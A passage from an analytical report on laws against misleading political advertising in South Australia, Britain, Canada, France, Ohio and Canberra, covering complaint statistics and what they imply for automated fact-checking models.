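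In South Australia, a complainant objected to a claim of $5 million in overspending when the actual figure was $3.8 million. According to Ng, the complaint failed because the error was not material, although the advertiser had overstated the amount by almost a third.

Labor did less well with an advertisement for the 2022 election that claimed ambulance ramping "is worse than ever". Ramping means keeping patients waiting in ambulances outside hospitals that have no room for them. The Liberals complained, and the commissioner ordered Labor to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction, according to *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn’t everyone else?* (Farrell, 2026). It also reports that patients spent 1,522 hours ramped in February 2022, 47 per cent less than the 2,868 hours in October 2021.

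The percentage size of the error only partly explains why one complaint failed and the other succeeded. Another difference appears when the correct fact is put into each advertisement. "They overspent by $3.8 million" is still the same accusation, only slightly weaker. "Ramping is about half what it was four months ago" is no longer a criticism, and the government might have said it in its own favour.

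The ramping case also shows why materiality has to be a separate requirement. A single worse month in the past is enough to make "worse than ever" inaccurate. Suppose the October figure had been 1,530 hours, eight more than February's. Labor's claim would still have been inaccurate, and readers would still have wrongly believed that February was the worst month on record. But ramping would have been near its peak, and it is hard to see how eight hours could matter to anyone's vote.

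Labor could have argued that "worse than ever" is an exaggeration nobody takes literally, but that argument is weak for something that can be counted in hours. A better argument was that ramping may vary with the season, so February 2022 could have been much worse than earlier Februaries even though it was better than October. Farrell compares only the two months, which is enough to refute the literal claim but does not show whether ramping had improved over the life of the government. A model should report the monthly comparison, explain that it disproves Labor's wording, and then look for annual figures, since a user who asks about the claim probably wants to know whether the problem was getting worse.

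### The result of the election

Justice Bleby appeared to set a much higher threshold in 2002 in *Featherston v Tully (No 2)*, the case about the candidate who had denied ever contemplating support for a Labor government. Bleby linked "material extent" to whether voters had been deprived of a "fair and free opportunity of electing the candidate which the majority might prefer". On a strict reading, an advertisement would breach section 113 only if it denied voters that opportunity. This is hard to reconcile with *King*, in which Prior found a breach even though the advertisement had not affected the result and was not likely to. The judges in *Cameron v Becker* also upheld the conviction without considering any effect on the election.

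Separating the offence from the power to overturn an election resolves most of the conflict. Section 113 creates the offence, while section 107 allows the Court of Disputed Returns to void an election if misleading advertising affected the result. In *King*, the petitioner proved a breach of section 113 but failed under section 107. If an advertisement had to change the result before it could be misleading "to a material extent", the separate condition in section 107 would be redundant.

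Bleby's words can also be read more mildly. He referred to the voters' opportunity to choose, which they can lose even in a seat where the same candidate would have won anyway. A voter who abandoned the independent in 1997 because of the Liberal advertisement was misled about something important, whoever won the seat. Ng, drawing on a commentary on *Featherston*, takes the test to be whether a substantial number of voters are likely to have been misled, not whether the election result would otherwise have been different.

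Some doubt remains, because Bleby's phrase concerns the electorate as a whole, and a commissioner ruling in the last week of a campaign cannot count how many people believed an advertisement. But Bleby's account of materiality did not decide the case, because the candidate's denial was mainly a statement of intention and was not misleading at the time. *King* gives the more usable rule that an advertisement needs only the potential to affect the result. A model cannot measure a claim's effect on an election, but it can apply a similar test by judging whether someone who relied on the claim would probably reach a different conclusion on learning the correct facts.

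### The proposal to drop the threshold

After the January 2009 by-election in Frome, South Australia's electoral commissioner recommended removing the words about material extent from section 113. Almost half of the complaints the commission received concerned this section, according to Ng. The commissioner argued that having to prove an advertisement would affect the outcome was onerous and distracted from running the election, and that it would be better to monitor electoral material "based on accuracy alone".

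The complaint assumes the strict reading of *Featherston*. If *King* is right, nobody has to prove an effect on the outcome, and the burden is much lighter than the commissioner thought. Dropping the materiality threshold might not have saved much work. The commission would have had one fewer question to decide in each case, but parties would have had a reason to report every rounded figure and out-of-date total in their opponents' leaflets.

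There is also a constitutional objection. The High Court of Australia has held that the Constitution implies a freedom of political communication, and that a law restricting it must be proportionate. The law must suit a legitimate purpose, have no obvious and less restrictive alternative, and not restrict communication more than its benefits justify. Protecting voters from serious deception is a strong reason to restrict advertising, but fining a party for writing $5 million instead of $3.8 million is much harder to justify because voters gain so little. Section 113 still includes the words about material extent. Pender (2022), in *Regulating Truth and Lies in Political Advertising*, concludes that the existing South Australian and Canberra laws would probably survive the High Court's current test, but that stricter ones might not.

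A model has no reason to ignore small errors, because correcting a figure doesn't punish anyone. A user who asks about the $5 million should learn that the amount was $3.8 million. Materiality affects the next step, which is explaining how much the error matters. If the model only calls the claim "false," the user may conclude that there was no overspending.

### One verdict for every breach

Weatherill, the former premier with the egg post, told Ng that minor and technical breaches become as notorious as a big lie about a central issue, because the commissioner finds both to be false and misleading. He called this a "false equivalence" and a flaw in the system. The material extent test is supposed to exclude trivial errors, but everything above its single threshold receives the same public description. The commissioner's response can range from a warning to a demand for a retraction, but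 a voter who sees only a headline about a misleading advertisement will not know which it was.

One-word ratings from a model have the same flaw. A model would rate both Labor's egg post and its Castley advertisement "false", although the first described a code of conduct as if it were already in force and the second misrepresented an opponent's position on abortion. One-word ratings also mislead users about claims below the threshold, such as the $5 million claim. A model that had to choose between "true" and "false" would either endorse a wrong figure or deny that the overspending happened.

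A graded scale from "true" through "half true" to "false" avoids that choice, but it places claims on a single line when they can be faulty in different ways. "Half true" could describe the overspending claim, where the event was real but the amount was wrong. It could also describe the energy plan, where the savings were real but the Liberals took credit for too much of them, or the 1997 advertisement, which correctly described how some people's preferences would flow but wrongly presented this as automatic. A voter should react differently to each error. The first hardly matters, the second removes most of the reason for preferring the plan, and the third could lead someone to vote for a candidate they did not want.

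The grades are also hard to use for testing. Two careful people can agree on every fact about the energy plan and still disagree on whether it is "half true" or "mostly false", because one gives more weight to the genuine modelling and the other to the impression it left. If a tester marks a model wrong whenever its grade differs from a human fact-checker's, the score will mix such disagreements with mistakes about the evidence. A tester who asks separately what is incorrect, what a reader would wrongly believe and whether it would matter to a vote can see where the model and the fact-checker disagree.

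A platform may have room for only a few words beside a post, but it can use them to state what is wrong with the claim instead of grading it. For the 1997 advertisement, the label could be "You decide where your preferences go". For the overspending claim, it could be "Overstated: the figure was $3.8 million", which corrects the error without suggesting that the advertiser made up the whole claim.

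## Who must prove what, and how sure the judge must be

After working out what an advertisement means and how it might mislead, a judge must still decide how to handle doubt. The evidence may be incomplete, and the advertiser may have believed the claim. Legal systems handle these problems with separate rules that people often confuse.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof is how sure the judge must be before ruling against the speaker. The rule on fault determines whether the speaker's knowledge matters. Suppose the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that a claim is false, and the candidate who made it sincerely believed it. A judge would find the claim false on the balance of probabilities, the usual civil standard, but not beyond reasonable doubt. If the law punishes only knowing falsehood, the candidate has committed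 no offence, even if later evidence proves the claim false beyond all doubt.

| Procedure | Who has to make the case | How sure the judge must be | Speaker's state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia: commissioner's request to withdraw or retract | The complainant supplies evidence and the advertiser can respond | The commissioner must be "satisfied" | Irrelevant |
| South Australia: Supreme Court order to withdraw or retract | Electoral commissioner | Beyond reasonable doubt | Irrelevant |
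| South Australia: prosecution | Prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt | Matters only as a defence |
| South Australia: petition to void an election | Petitioner | Balance of probabilities | Petitioner need not prove it |
| Britain: election petition under section 106 | Petitioner, once the speaker has pointed to some evidence of belief | Beyond reasonable doubt | Disbelief, or belief without reasonable grounds |
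| New Zealand: prosecution | Prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt | Knowledge that the statement is false, and intent to influence votes |
| Canada: prosecution over false claims about candidates | Prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt | Knowledge that the statement is false, and intent to affect the result |
| France: urgent order against online content | Applicant | Falsity must be manifest | The spreading must be deliberate |

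*How and Why to Regulate False Political Advertising in Australia* (Hill, Douglass and Baltutis, 2022) reprints South Australia's section 113 in full. The state's standards of proof do not rise neatly with the stakes. The Supreme Court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt before it orders a retraction, yet a court can void a whole election on the balance of probabilities. To void an election, the petitioner must also show that the advertising affected the result, which is probably the harder part.

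An advertiser who thinks the commissioner's evidence is thin therefore has some reason to refuse a request and wait for the court. But if the court later convicts the advertiser, it will take the refusal into account when setting the fine.

At the first step, the burden falls on the complainant. In 2018 the commission closed 14 of its 38 complaints about misleading advertising because the complainants had supplied too little evidence, not because it had found the advertisements accurate.

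### Honest mistakes in South Australia

Section 113 is a strict liability offence, so the prosecution does not have to prove that the advertiser knew the statement was wrong or was careless about it. Hill and colleagues defend this rule because a false claim can change votes whether or not its author believed it. They also think that prosecutors in New Zealand would find it extremely difficult to prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. They report that Graeme Edgeler, a Wellington barrister, expected no one ever to be convicted under the New Zealand law, although his reason was the difficulty of proving that a statement was false, not that the advertiser knew it was.

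Strict liability still allows defences. The statutory defence covers only people who had no part in the content, but the judges in *Cameron v Becker* also recognised a common-law defence for people who wrote or approved the advertisement. According to Hill and colleagues, Justice Olsson found nothing in section 113 that excluded a defence of "honest and reasonable mistake". The defendant has to point to evidence of the mistake, and the prosecution then has to disprove the mistake or show that it was unreasonable.

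Cameron's reading of the radio interview was too unreasonable for this defence. A candidate who repeats an official unemployment figure that the statistics agency later corrects would have a much better defence. The commissioner could still ask that candidate for a retraction, because the power to ask depends only on what the advertisement contains. Similarly, a model can correct the figure without deciding whether the candidate was to blame.

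### The Woolas leaflets

Phil Woolas, a Labour MP and former minister, kept the English seat of Oldham East and Saddleworth in May 2010 by 103 votes. Elwyn Watkins, the Liberal Democrat runner-up, challenged the result over Labour's election leaflets. One leaflet said Watkins had sought the support of Muslims who advocated violence against Woolas. Another said he had refused to condemn extremists who had threatened Woolas, and a third said he had broken a promise to live in the constituency.

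Section 106 gives the speaker a defence only if "he can show" a reasonable belief, which reads as though he must prove his innocence. Woolas's counsel argued that this burden would deny him a fair trial. According to the Law Gazette's *Election rules*, the two judges of the election court put the burden on Watkins and applied the criminal standard, although the proceedings were civil. Woolas had only an "evidential burden": he had to point to some evidence of his belief, which Watkins then had to overcome. UK Human Rights Blog's *Phil Woolas loses his seat and has judicial review refused* (2010) reports that the judges compared this with a rape trial, where a defendant who claims to have believed in consent must produce evidence of that belief.

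Watkins met the standard. The judges were "sure" that the statements about extremists were untrue and that Woolas had not believed them, according to the BBC's *Phil Woolas election re-run judgement*. They also ruled against him on the promise and declared the election void.

The ruling drew heavy criticism. Woolas's solicitor warned that it would "inevitably chill political speech", and *The Times* argued that Watkins could have sued for libel instead. The UK Human Rights Blog suspected that the leaflets' inflammatory subject had mattered more than their falsity. The criminal standard of proof partly answers that suspicion, because the judges had to be sure about the facts however offensive they found the leaflets. But the standard doesn't help decide which statements about a politician count as personal.

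The High Court of Justice (2010) reviewed that question a few weeks later. Its three judges did not revisit the findings of fact, because the law allowed no appeal against them. They rejected the election court's view that a statement could be about a candidate's political and personal conduct at once, and held that a court has to choose. They treated living in the constituency, and breaking a promise to do so, as part of Watkins's political position. Otherwise judges would have to ask why politicians break their promises, and whether obeying the party whip is a good excuse.

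The High Court upheld the findings on the other two statements, so Woolas still lost his seat and could not stand again for three years. In the court's view, accusing Watkins of "wooing the extremist vote" would have been lawful political exaggeration, but the leaflet also said that these extremists advocated violence. That made it an attack on his personal character, because it implied that he condoned criminal threats.

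The rule on fault helped determine where the judges drew this line. Section 106 covers careless statements as well as lies, and the High Court of Justice thought ordinary political argument could hardly survive if people faced criminal penalties for carelessly misstating an opponent's position. It quoted an earlier judge's remark that people "leap to conclusions on inadequate evidence". South Australia's law covers political claims and requires no proof of dishonesty or carelessness, but its penalties are much lighter, and a reasonable mistake is a defence.

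The two courts also described the finding on the broken-promise leaflet differently. The election court said Woolas had not believed the statement, while the High Court thought the finding was apparently one of negligence. Woolas had accepted that, when the leaflet went out, he did not think Watkins was living elsewhere, but he maintained that the statement referred to an earlier period, from April 2007 to February 2010. The election court decided that readers would not take it that way. A speaker can therefore disbelieve what the audience understood without disbelieving what he meant to say, and calling him a liar requires a finding on both.

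### A missing word in Canada

In 2018, Canada's Parliament rewrote its ban on false claims about candidates and left out the word "knowingly". The Canadian Constitution Foundation, an advocacy group, challenged the new law, and in February 2021 an Ontario court struck it down as an unjustified limit on free expression.

The ruling was narrower than this suggests. *Why a Canadian Law Prohibiting False Statements* (Gaumond, 2021) explains that the government conceded that a ban on accidental falsehoods would be unjustifiable. The government argued that the law still implicitly required speakers to know their statements were false, and that the deletion had only removed a redundant word. The judge therefore had to decide what the provision meant, and did not weigh the case for punishing people who spread falsehoods by mistake.

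She noticed that other offences in the same Act mentioned knowledge whenever they required it. The government's own evidence was inconsistent. According to Gee (2021), in *Can the Government Prohibit the Spread of Falsehoods in an Election?*, the director of investigations in the election commissioner's office swore first that the law covered only statements the speaker knew to be false, and then that it could cover reckless speakers. Reckless speakers are aware that a statement may be false but make it anyway, which is different from knowing that it is false. Recklessness is enough under actual malice, the American test that Ohio used.

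The ruling leaves open whether other laws without a knowledge requirement could be justified. The Canadian offence carried up to five years in prison or a fine of $50,000, while South Australia's carries no prison term. The Ontario court also heard no argument about a law with a defence of reasonable mistake.

That June, Parliament restored the word "knowingly" to the offence but not to the ban. Under the *Canada Elections Act* (Government of Canada, 2021), a person commits the offence by "knowingly" contravening the ban. The wording of the ban (Government of Canada, *Canada Elections Act*, 2019) stayed in force without the word until June 2026. Under that wording, someone who honestly misreported a candidate's degree during a campaign, hoping to affect the result, broke the rule but committed no offence. Canada's newest offence, in the *Strong and Free Elections Act* (Government of Canada,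 2026), avoids this problem by punishing people who try to affect or disrupt an election with a statement about voting procedures, vote counting or results that they "know is false or misleading".

Prosecutors may find it too hard to prove that a speaker knew a claim was false. Gaumond wrote in 2021 that no court had convicted anyone of making false claims about a candidate under this provision or its predecessors in more than a century.

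### The hospital tweet

France passed a law in December 2018 that lets a judge order a platform to stop the spread of false claims before an election. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, limited this power to claims that are obviously false and can be objectively shown to be so. Partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations do not qualify.

On 1 May 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, tweeted that people had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, assaulted its staff and injured a policeman. Demonstrators had entered the hospital grounds, and a witness told *Le Monde* that they were only sheltering from tear gas. A member of the European Parliament and a French senator asked the court to have the tweet removed. *First urgent application to block dissemination of a tweet* (Blocman, 2019) reports that this was the first case under the law.

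The Tribunal de Grande Instance de Paris (2019) accepted that the demonstrators had not attacked the intensive care unit and that no medical staff had been injured. It called Castaner's tweet exaggerated but held that it was not manifestly inaccurate or misleading, because it had some link to a real intrusion. The application would have failed anyway, because nobody had shown that bots or paid promotion had spread the tweet, and newspapers had contested it so quickly that the judges saw no manifest risk to the vote.

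A test that protects any claim with some link to real events will protect most effective half-truths. The South Australian Liberals' 1997 advertisement about preferences would probably pass it, because some voters' preferences did go to Labor. The French standard makes more sense as a limit on removing speech at short notice, but is a poor guide to accuracy. A chatbot that cited the French ruling as evidence that demonstrators had attacked the hospital would be badly wrong.

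How sure a model must be can depend on what it is about to do. If a platform labels 1,000 posts as false and is 80 per cent sure of each, it should expect to mislabel about 200. Those labels are public accusations, so the platform needs a higher standard or a milder label. In a private chat, the model can tell the user that a claim is probably false and explain what could change that estimate.

### Claims that only a government can document

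In each of these procedures, someone has to make a case against the speaker. The opposite approach is to require speakers to substantiate everything first. Television vetting in the 2001 Australian federal election partly had this effect, because it blocked broad opposition claims of a kind that a government could have documented. That account comes largely from a strategist for Labor, the opposition party, which lost, so it is weak evidence about how the vetters treated the two sides overall.

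The problem is still plausible, because a government has departments that can produce figures and modelling on request, while an opposition often has to rely on leaked papers and what hospital staff tell it. A rule that demands documents from both sides would therefore silence the opposition more often. The opposition may also be unable to prove a true claim about hospitals because the proof is in a minister's office.

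Two South Australian corrections from 2021 show why a lack of evidence means more in some cases than in others. One was for a post in which Malinauskas claimed there were secret plans to cut even more doctors and nurses. At the commissioner's request, he published a retraction saying that the claim was incorrect and that his "office did not have sufficient evidence to support" it.

Official staffing figures could contradict Malinauskas's suggestion of earlier cuts. The claim of a secret plan was harder to disprove, because the government would hold most of the evidence and little of it would be public. Since Malinauskas complied promptly, the commissioner never had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that no such plan existed.

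The other correction concerned the Liberals' O-Bahn flyer, which claimed, again without evidence, that Labor planned to extend the busway. A party that wants votes for a transport project normally announces it. A government department had also already found that the extension would destroy too many homes and trees, so Labor was unlikely to adopt it quietly. The lack of evidence therefore made the flyer's claim very doubtful, but it was a much weaker reason for voters to doubt the claim about health cuts.

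An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and a thorough search finds no public evidence for it. If a true claim of that kind would leave such evidence 95 per cent of the time, the chance that this one is true falls to about 5 per cent. If a true claim would leave evidence only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. A model should likewise consider how likely a true claim would be to leave evidence when it decides how much a failed search counts against the claim, though in practice the search may not be thorough.

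### "Unsupported", "false" and "lie"

No statute sets the burden of proof for an AI model, so its designers choose a rule, perhaps without noticing. Labelling every unconfirmed claim false puts the burden on whoever makes an accusation, and will often favour the government. If the model instead accepts whatever it cannot refute, the accused bears the burden, and a campaign can accuse an opponent of any secret plan it invents.

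"Unsupported" should be a separate finding from "false". On the health claim, a model could report that staffing figures contradict the suggestion of earlier cuts, that it found no good evidence of a plan for more, and that such a plan might not be public. On the O-Bahn flyer, it could call the claim probably false. In both cases it should state where it searched, because "I found no evidence in the party's published policies" is a much weaker claim than "there is no evidence".

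Calling a claim a lie requires still more evidence. The judges in the Woolas case reached their finding after a four-day trial about leaflets that his team had drafted and he had approved. A model that has only the leaflets cannot determine what he knew. It may find better evidence elsewhere, such as a court's finding, which it can attribute to the court, or an email in which the speaker admits the truth. Repeating a claim after a published correction is also some evidence that the speaker knows it is false, though they may think the correction is wrong.

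Whether a mistake was reasonable is easier to judge, because it depends less on what the speaker was thinking. A model could compare Labor's schools advertisement with the radio interview and conclude that no careful listener would have understood the interview the way the advertisement presented it. That is a serious criticism, and the model could make it without guessing whether Cameron believed his own advertisement.

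### Measuring how often a model guesses

A model can abstain properly only if it recognises when it does not know enough. One way to test part of this ability is to ask it factual questions and, among those it does not answer correctly, count how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

This guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a guessing rate of 60 per cent gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, while one with a rate of 5 per cent gives 2 wrong answers and declines 38. A low rate isn't enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

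Such a test also covers only some of the doubt in political claims. Its questions have known answers, so declining one indicates a gap in the model's own knowledge. With the supposed plan for secret health cuts, the gap was in the public record, and even a model with access to everything ever published on the subject could have no basis for a verdict. A test for this second kind of doubt would mix claims that the record contradicts with claims it doesn't address, and check whether the model calls only the first kind false. It should include accusations by governments as well as by oppositions, since a model that treats a lack of official evidence as disproof will make most of its errors against the side without access to government files.

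## Who complains, and how often complaints succeed

South Australia's electoral commission rules only on advertisements that somebody complains about. Mick Sherry, the commissioner at the 2018 and 2022 elections, told Ng that it lacks the resources to monitor campaign material itself. Its rulings therefore cover a small part of what campaigns publish, mostly material that a rival wanted examined. A chatbot's users also choose which claims it judges, and that choice affects how far anyone can trust its verdicts.

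### Seven state elections

The Electoral Commission of South Australia (ECSA) reports after each state election on the complaints it received about misleading advertising.

| State election | Complaints | Requests to withdraw, retract or stop publishing | Warnings and other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 40 | 6 | No data |
| 2002 | 53 | 0 | No data |
| 2006 | 32 | 0 or no data | No data |
| 2010 | 63 | 2 | 2 |
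| 2014 | 90 or 35 | 11 | 0 |
| 2018 | 38 | 16 | 4 |
| 2022 | 117 | 20 | 4 |

Secondary sources give different figures for the last three rows. The Australia Institute and Ng's table both give 35 complaints for 2018, but Ng's text gives 38. ECSA's *2018 Election Report* gives 38 for 2018 and 35 for 2014, so the 35 may have been copied from the wrong column.

The 2014 figure is harder to establish because both secondary tables list 90. ECSA warned that its 2018 method, which counted each allegation against a section of the Act, differed from the method in its 2014 report. That may explain the gap. Complaints either fell by more than half between 2014 and 2018 or hardly changed, depending on which figure is comparable, so the table is poor evidence of a steady rise since the 1990s.

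The increase after 2018 is much clearer. Sherry told a federal inquiry that the 2022 election had drawn 122 complaints, up from 38 in 2018, according to Kalkine Media's *Policing truth in campaign ads 'difficult'*. The commission's report on the 2022 election, ECSA's *After the election*, gives 117. The commission may have reclassified five complaints between the two counts. On either count, complaints roughly tripled in four years.

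For the 2026 election, Farrell knew of no reported objection or retraction by 20 March, in the last week of the campaign. This is weak evidence that nobody complained, since failed complaints seldom make the news. The commissioner had planned to double the staff who investigate claims, which suggests the office expected to be busy. ECSA published its 2018 and 2022 counts the year after each election, and a 2026 count would appear in 2027 on the same timetable.

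### What happened to the complaints

In 2022 the commissioner found no breach in 83 of the 117 cases, and the complainant supplied too little evidence in another 10. The commissioner acted on the other 24, requesting nine retractions and two other remedies, telling advertisers to stop publishing in 11 cases, and issuing two warnings. About one complaint in five therefore succeeded, if a warning counts as success.

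None of them led to a prosecution. One reason is that the commissioner decides on the balance of probabilities, according to ECSA, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove the same breach beyond reasonable doubt. David Gully, a former deputy commissioner, told Ng that nobody was prosecuted for many years after the late 1990s, until a council candidate was in 2018. Gully worried that campaigners might come to see the commission as a "toothless tiger".

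The 2018 results looked better for complainants. The commission took 20 actions that year, found no breach in nine cases and lacked evidence in 14. That makes 43 outcomes from 38 complaints, so some complaints must have led to more than one action. If none of the actions came from the 23 unsuccessful complaints, the other 15 succeeded, or about 39 per cent. Four years later the commission had 79 more complaints, but only nine more succeeded.

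A failed complaint does not show that the advertisement was true, because an inaccurate statement may not meet section 113's other requirements. ECSA reports "common misconceptions" about those requirements. A complaint can also fail even if the complainant is right that the advertisement is unfair.

The low success rate also does not show that most complainants were acting in bad faith, because some did not know how to complain. In 2018 more than a third of complaints failed for lack of evidence. By 2022, when complainants had an online form with instructions, fewer than a tenth did. The form may have helped, although ECSA still found that a number of people ignored the instructions. With better paperwork, the commissioner could reach a decision on more complaints, and usually found that the advertisement had not broken the law.

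### Parties watching each other

The major parties lodge most of the complaints about state elections. Sherry told Ng that the parties actively watch one another, which saves the commission some work. A party's staff know its policies and record, so they can spot a false claim about either faster than an official could.

Complainants also have a lot to gain from a ruling. Sherry told the federal inquiry that a complainant would "quite often" be in front of the media within half an hour of receiving the commission's letter, holding it up and calling the opponent a liar. The commissioner has made no finding about whether the opponent knew the claim was false.

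The former premier Jay Weatherill said that a finding against a party would be a major story, even if it did not lead the evening news, and that the party would lose a day of a four-week campaign. Another party claimed to have wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars pulping material over a single word or sentence because it feared such a finding. That is far more than the maximum fine, so the publicity probably deters parties more than the penalty does.

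Making a complaint takes comparatively little effort or money. The complainant has to gather some evidence and perhaps pay a lawyer, and the main risk is that, if the complaint fails, the opponent will announce that the commissioner has cleared the advertisement. Opposing parties can both succeed with complaints against each other. In 2018 Labor's complaint led to the finding against the Liberal energy plan, and a Liberal complaint led to the one against Senator Gallacher's flyer, as SBS reported.

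Complaints also arise outside party rivalry. South Australia's council elections come under a separate law with an equivalent rule on misleading material. These elections have more than 1,000 individual candidates, who know the rules less well than the major parties do. InDaily's *Calls to strengthen voter authenticity and retime council elections* (2025) reports 570 alleged breaches of electoral law at the 2022 council elections, up from 371 in 2018. Most involved misleading or unauthorised material. The 2022 state election produced 218 alleged breaches of all kinds.

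### Complaints as a campaign tactic

A strategic complaint is one lodged mainly to burden or embarrass an opponent, whether or not it succeeds. Several of Ng's interviewees said South Australian parties had used the law this way in 2018 and 2022. Sam Hooper, a lawyer and Liberal volunteer, said each party lodged multiple complaints to "bog the other side down". A former party official called the law "a tool in the toolkit to be exploited" and said all parties behaved equally badly. Gully had seen no sign of strategic complaints up to the 2010 election.

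This evidence comes from a few party insiders, some of them anonymous, who have reason to think badly of their rivals' motives. The official's account is more credible than most because it includes the official's own side.

Nearly all the extra complaints in 2022 failed, which fits the insiders' account. It also fits Sherry's explanation that complaints increased because campaigns that used to put flyers in letterboxes now publish many posts on social media. More posts give honest complainants more to object to. ECSA's totals don't separate complaints by parties from complaints by voters, so they don't show how much of the increase was tactical.

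A complaint can be both strategic and correct. Labor presumably had some interest in the headlines when it complained about the energy plan, but the plan was still misleading. If the commissioner had rejected the complaint because of its motive, voters would have been worse off. Ng recommends letting commissioners dismiss vexatious complaints and enforcing the materiality threshold. The second seems safer because it depends on the advertisement, not on a guess about the complainant.

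A model should take the same view of its users. Someone who asks about a post because they want to humiliate its author may still have found a false claim.

### Ohio's probable-cause hearings

Under Ohio's former law, complainants could get useful publicity before anyone had decided whether the statement was false. Any person could file a complaint with the Ohio Elections Commission by attesting that a statement was knowingly or recklessly false. If the complaint arrived in the 90 days before a general election, a panel of commissioners had to meet within three days, or seven if there was good cause for delay. The panel decided only whether there was "probable cause" to send the case to the full commission.

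Probable cause is a very low standard. The full commission needed "clear and convincing evidence" to find a violation, but the panel did not have to hear any evidence and could meet without the speaker. It had to meet in public, with advance notice to the press, and had to consider even frivolous complaints unless they were technically defective.

Ohio Attorney General Michael DeWine made the fullest criticism of this system in 2014, while his office was defending the commission before the US Supreme Court. In a separate brief, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Ohio Attorney General Michael DeWine*, he argued that complainants were using the state's complaint process to gain an advantage without ever having to prove their case. Newspapers often reported a finding of probable cause as a finding that the candidate had lied, and the full commission rarely heard the case before the election.

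DeWine supported the argument with counts from the commission's files. Between 2001 and 2010, complaints under the section on candidates had these outcomes:

| Outcome | Cases | Share of the 510 |
|---|---|---|
| No probable cause | 260 | 51% |
| Complainant withdrew or stopped pursuing the case | 112 | 22% |
| Commission dismissed the case after a hearing | 48 | 9% |
| Commission found a violation | 90 | 18% |

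The share of violations is close to South Australia's success rate in 2022, although the two commissions applied different tests. DeWine inferred more from the 112 abandoned cases. Complainants typically dropped them after the election, which suggested to him that many had wanted only a damaging finding before the vote. But sincere complainants may also have seen no point in paying a lawyer to continue once the election was over.

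His evidence on timing has a similar weakness. Of 21 complaints about ballot issues in 2010 and 2011, 16 appear to have reached a panel within a week of the election. Campaigns do much of their advertising in those last days, so sincere complaints would cluster then too. The brief shows that the system let people benefit from weak complaints and that few complaints ended in a finding of a violation, but how many complainants set out to exploit the system can only be inferred.

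Even the full commission's findings were sometimes unreliable. The day before one election, the commissioners voted four to three that a union had made a false statement. About a year and a half later, an appeals court ordered that finding reversed. The judges considered the statement ambiguous and the union's interpretation of it rational.

Prosecution was unlikely. The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* found that the commission had referred no cases to prosecutors in the previous decade, according to ABA Journal's *The Mud Is Flung Despite State Laws Barring Political Lies*. Philip Richter, the commission's executive director, thought prosecutors should be pursuing criminals, "not chasing after false statements in campaign materials", unless a case was particularly egregious. For most speakers, the main burden was the hearing and the publicity, which the federal appeals court later counted against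 the law.

South Australian complainants have less to gain from a weak case. There is no public hearing to generate publicity, and they get a letter to show the media only if the commissioner finds a breach. The commissioner can also close a case that lacks evidence. But the opponent still has to answer the commission's questions, so complaining is worthwhile for a party that wants to keep the other side's lawyers busy.

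Platforms could recreate Ohio's problem with a label such as "disputed" or "under review". If the label appears whenever enough users report a post, an organised group can put it on any post it dislikes, and many readers will take it as a verdict. Ireland's planned label for content under investigation carries the same risk. A model could reduce the risk by checking the claim before any label appears, since it can make a first assessment in seconds rather than three days.

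### Three complaints in Canberra

Canberra's experience is the main evidence that parties need not abuse such a law. The territory first applied its rule at a general election in October 2024, and the party figures Ng interviewed described only three complaints. The Liberals made one and Independents for Canberra made two, all against Labor. The commissioner upheld only the one about the Castley advertisement.

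All the interviewees said the law had not been weaponised and had not chilled debate. They all supported it, including Labor's state secretary, whose party had been the target of every complaint the interviewees described. They criticised parts of the procedure, such as the lack of any appeal, but did not accuse one another of abusing it.

These are the parties' recollections, not an official count. The territory's electoral commissioners were still analysing their data when Ng finished the report in December 2024. The interviews would miss complaints from voters or candidates outside those parties, so the true total could be higher.

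One election is also limited evidence of how Canberra's parties will use complaints. Interviewees in South Australia said the tactical use of complaints began there in 2018, more than three decades after section 113 came into force, and Canberra's parties may also take time to learn this tactic. But Canberra's current habits could last. Labor's secretary described a relatively civil political culture, and the parties print their sources, which leaves opponents with fewer unsupported claims to complain about.

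The three complaints also show that a count of rulings can be misleading. Labor was the only party the interviewees knew to have been found in breach, but it was also the only party they had complained about, and nobody had tested the Liberals' advertisements.

### A judge who is right 85 per cent of the time

A platform can have a model check every political post or only those users ask about. This choice affects the share of checked claims that are false, and therefore how much readers can trust a verdict of "false".

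Suppose a judge, human or machine, correctly judges 85 per cent of true claims and 85 per cent of false ones. This figure is invented. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims when one in five is false and when one in fifty is false.

| | One in five is false | One in fifty is false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 20 |
| False claims the judge calls false | 170 | 17 |
| True claims | 800 | 980 |
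| True claims the judge calls false | 120 | 147 |
| All verdicts of "false" | 290 | 164 |
| Share of those verdicts that are right | 59% | 10% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. In the second, there are so many true claims that the ones it wrongly calls false far outnumber the false claims it catches. Its verdicts of "true" are much more reliable than its verdicts of "false". About 96 per cent of them are right in the first column and above 99 per cent in the second.

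The calculation assumes that every claim is either true or false, that the judge always gives a verdict, and that its accuracy stays the same when the mix of claims changes. None of these assumptions quite holds for political advertising. Many claims are partly accurate, and a good model would abstain on some of them. People probably ask about difficult claims more often than obvious ones, in which case a model that scored 85 per cent on a general test would do worse on its users' questions.

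Suppose one claim in fifty is false and an AI judge catches 85 per cent of the false ones. For about 90 per cent of its "false" verdicts to be right, it could wrongly reject only about one true claim in 500. A platform that scans every claim therefore needs a much stricter threshold for calling a claim false than one might expect from its model's accuracy, or a second check before it publishes a label.

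Waiting for complaints helps, because people tend to complain about claims that look wrong. That advantage shrinks if they become less selective. In South Australia, the share of complaints that led to action fell from about two in five to one in five between 2018 and 2022. Those shares are only a rough guide to how many claims were false, because the commissioner applies a narrower test. But if the share of false claims put to the judge that is right 85 per cent of the time fell by the same amount, the proportion of its "false" verdicts that were correct would drop from 79 to 59 per cent, even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

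### Choosing the target and the wording

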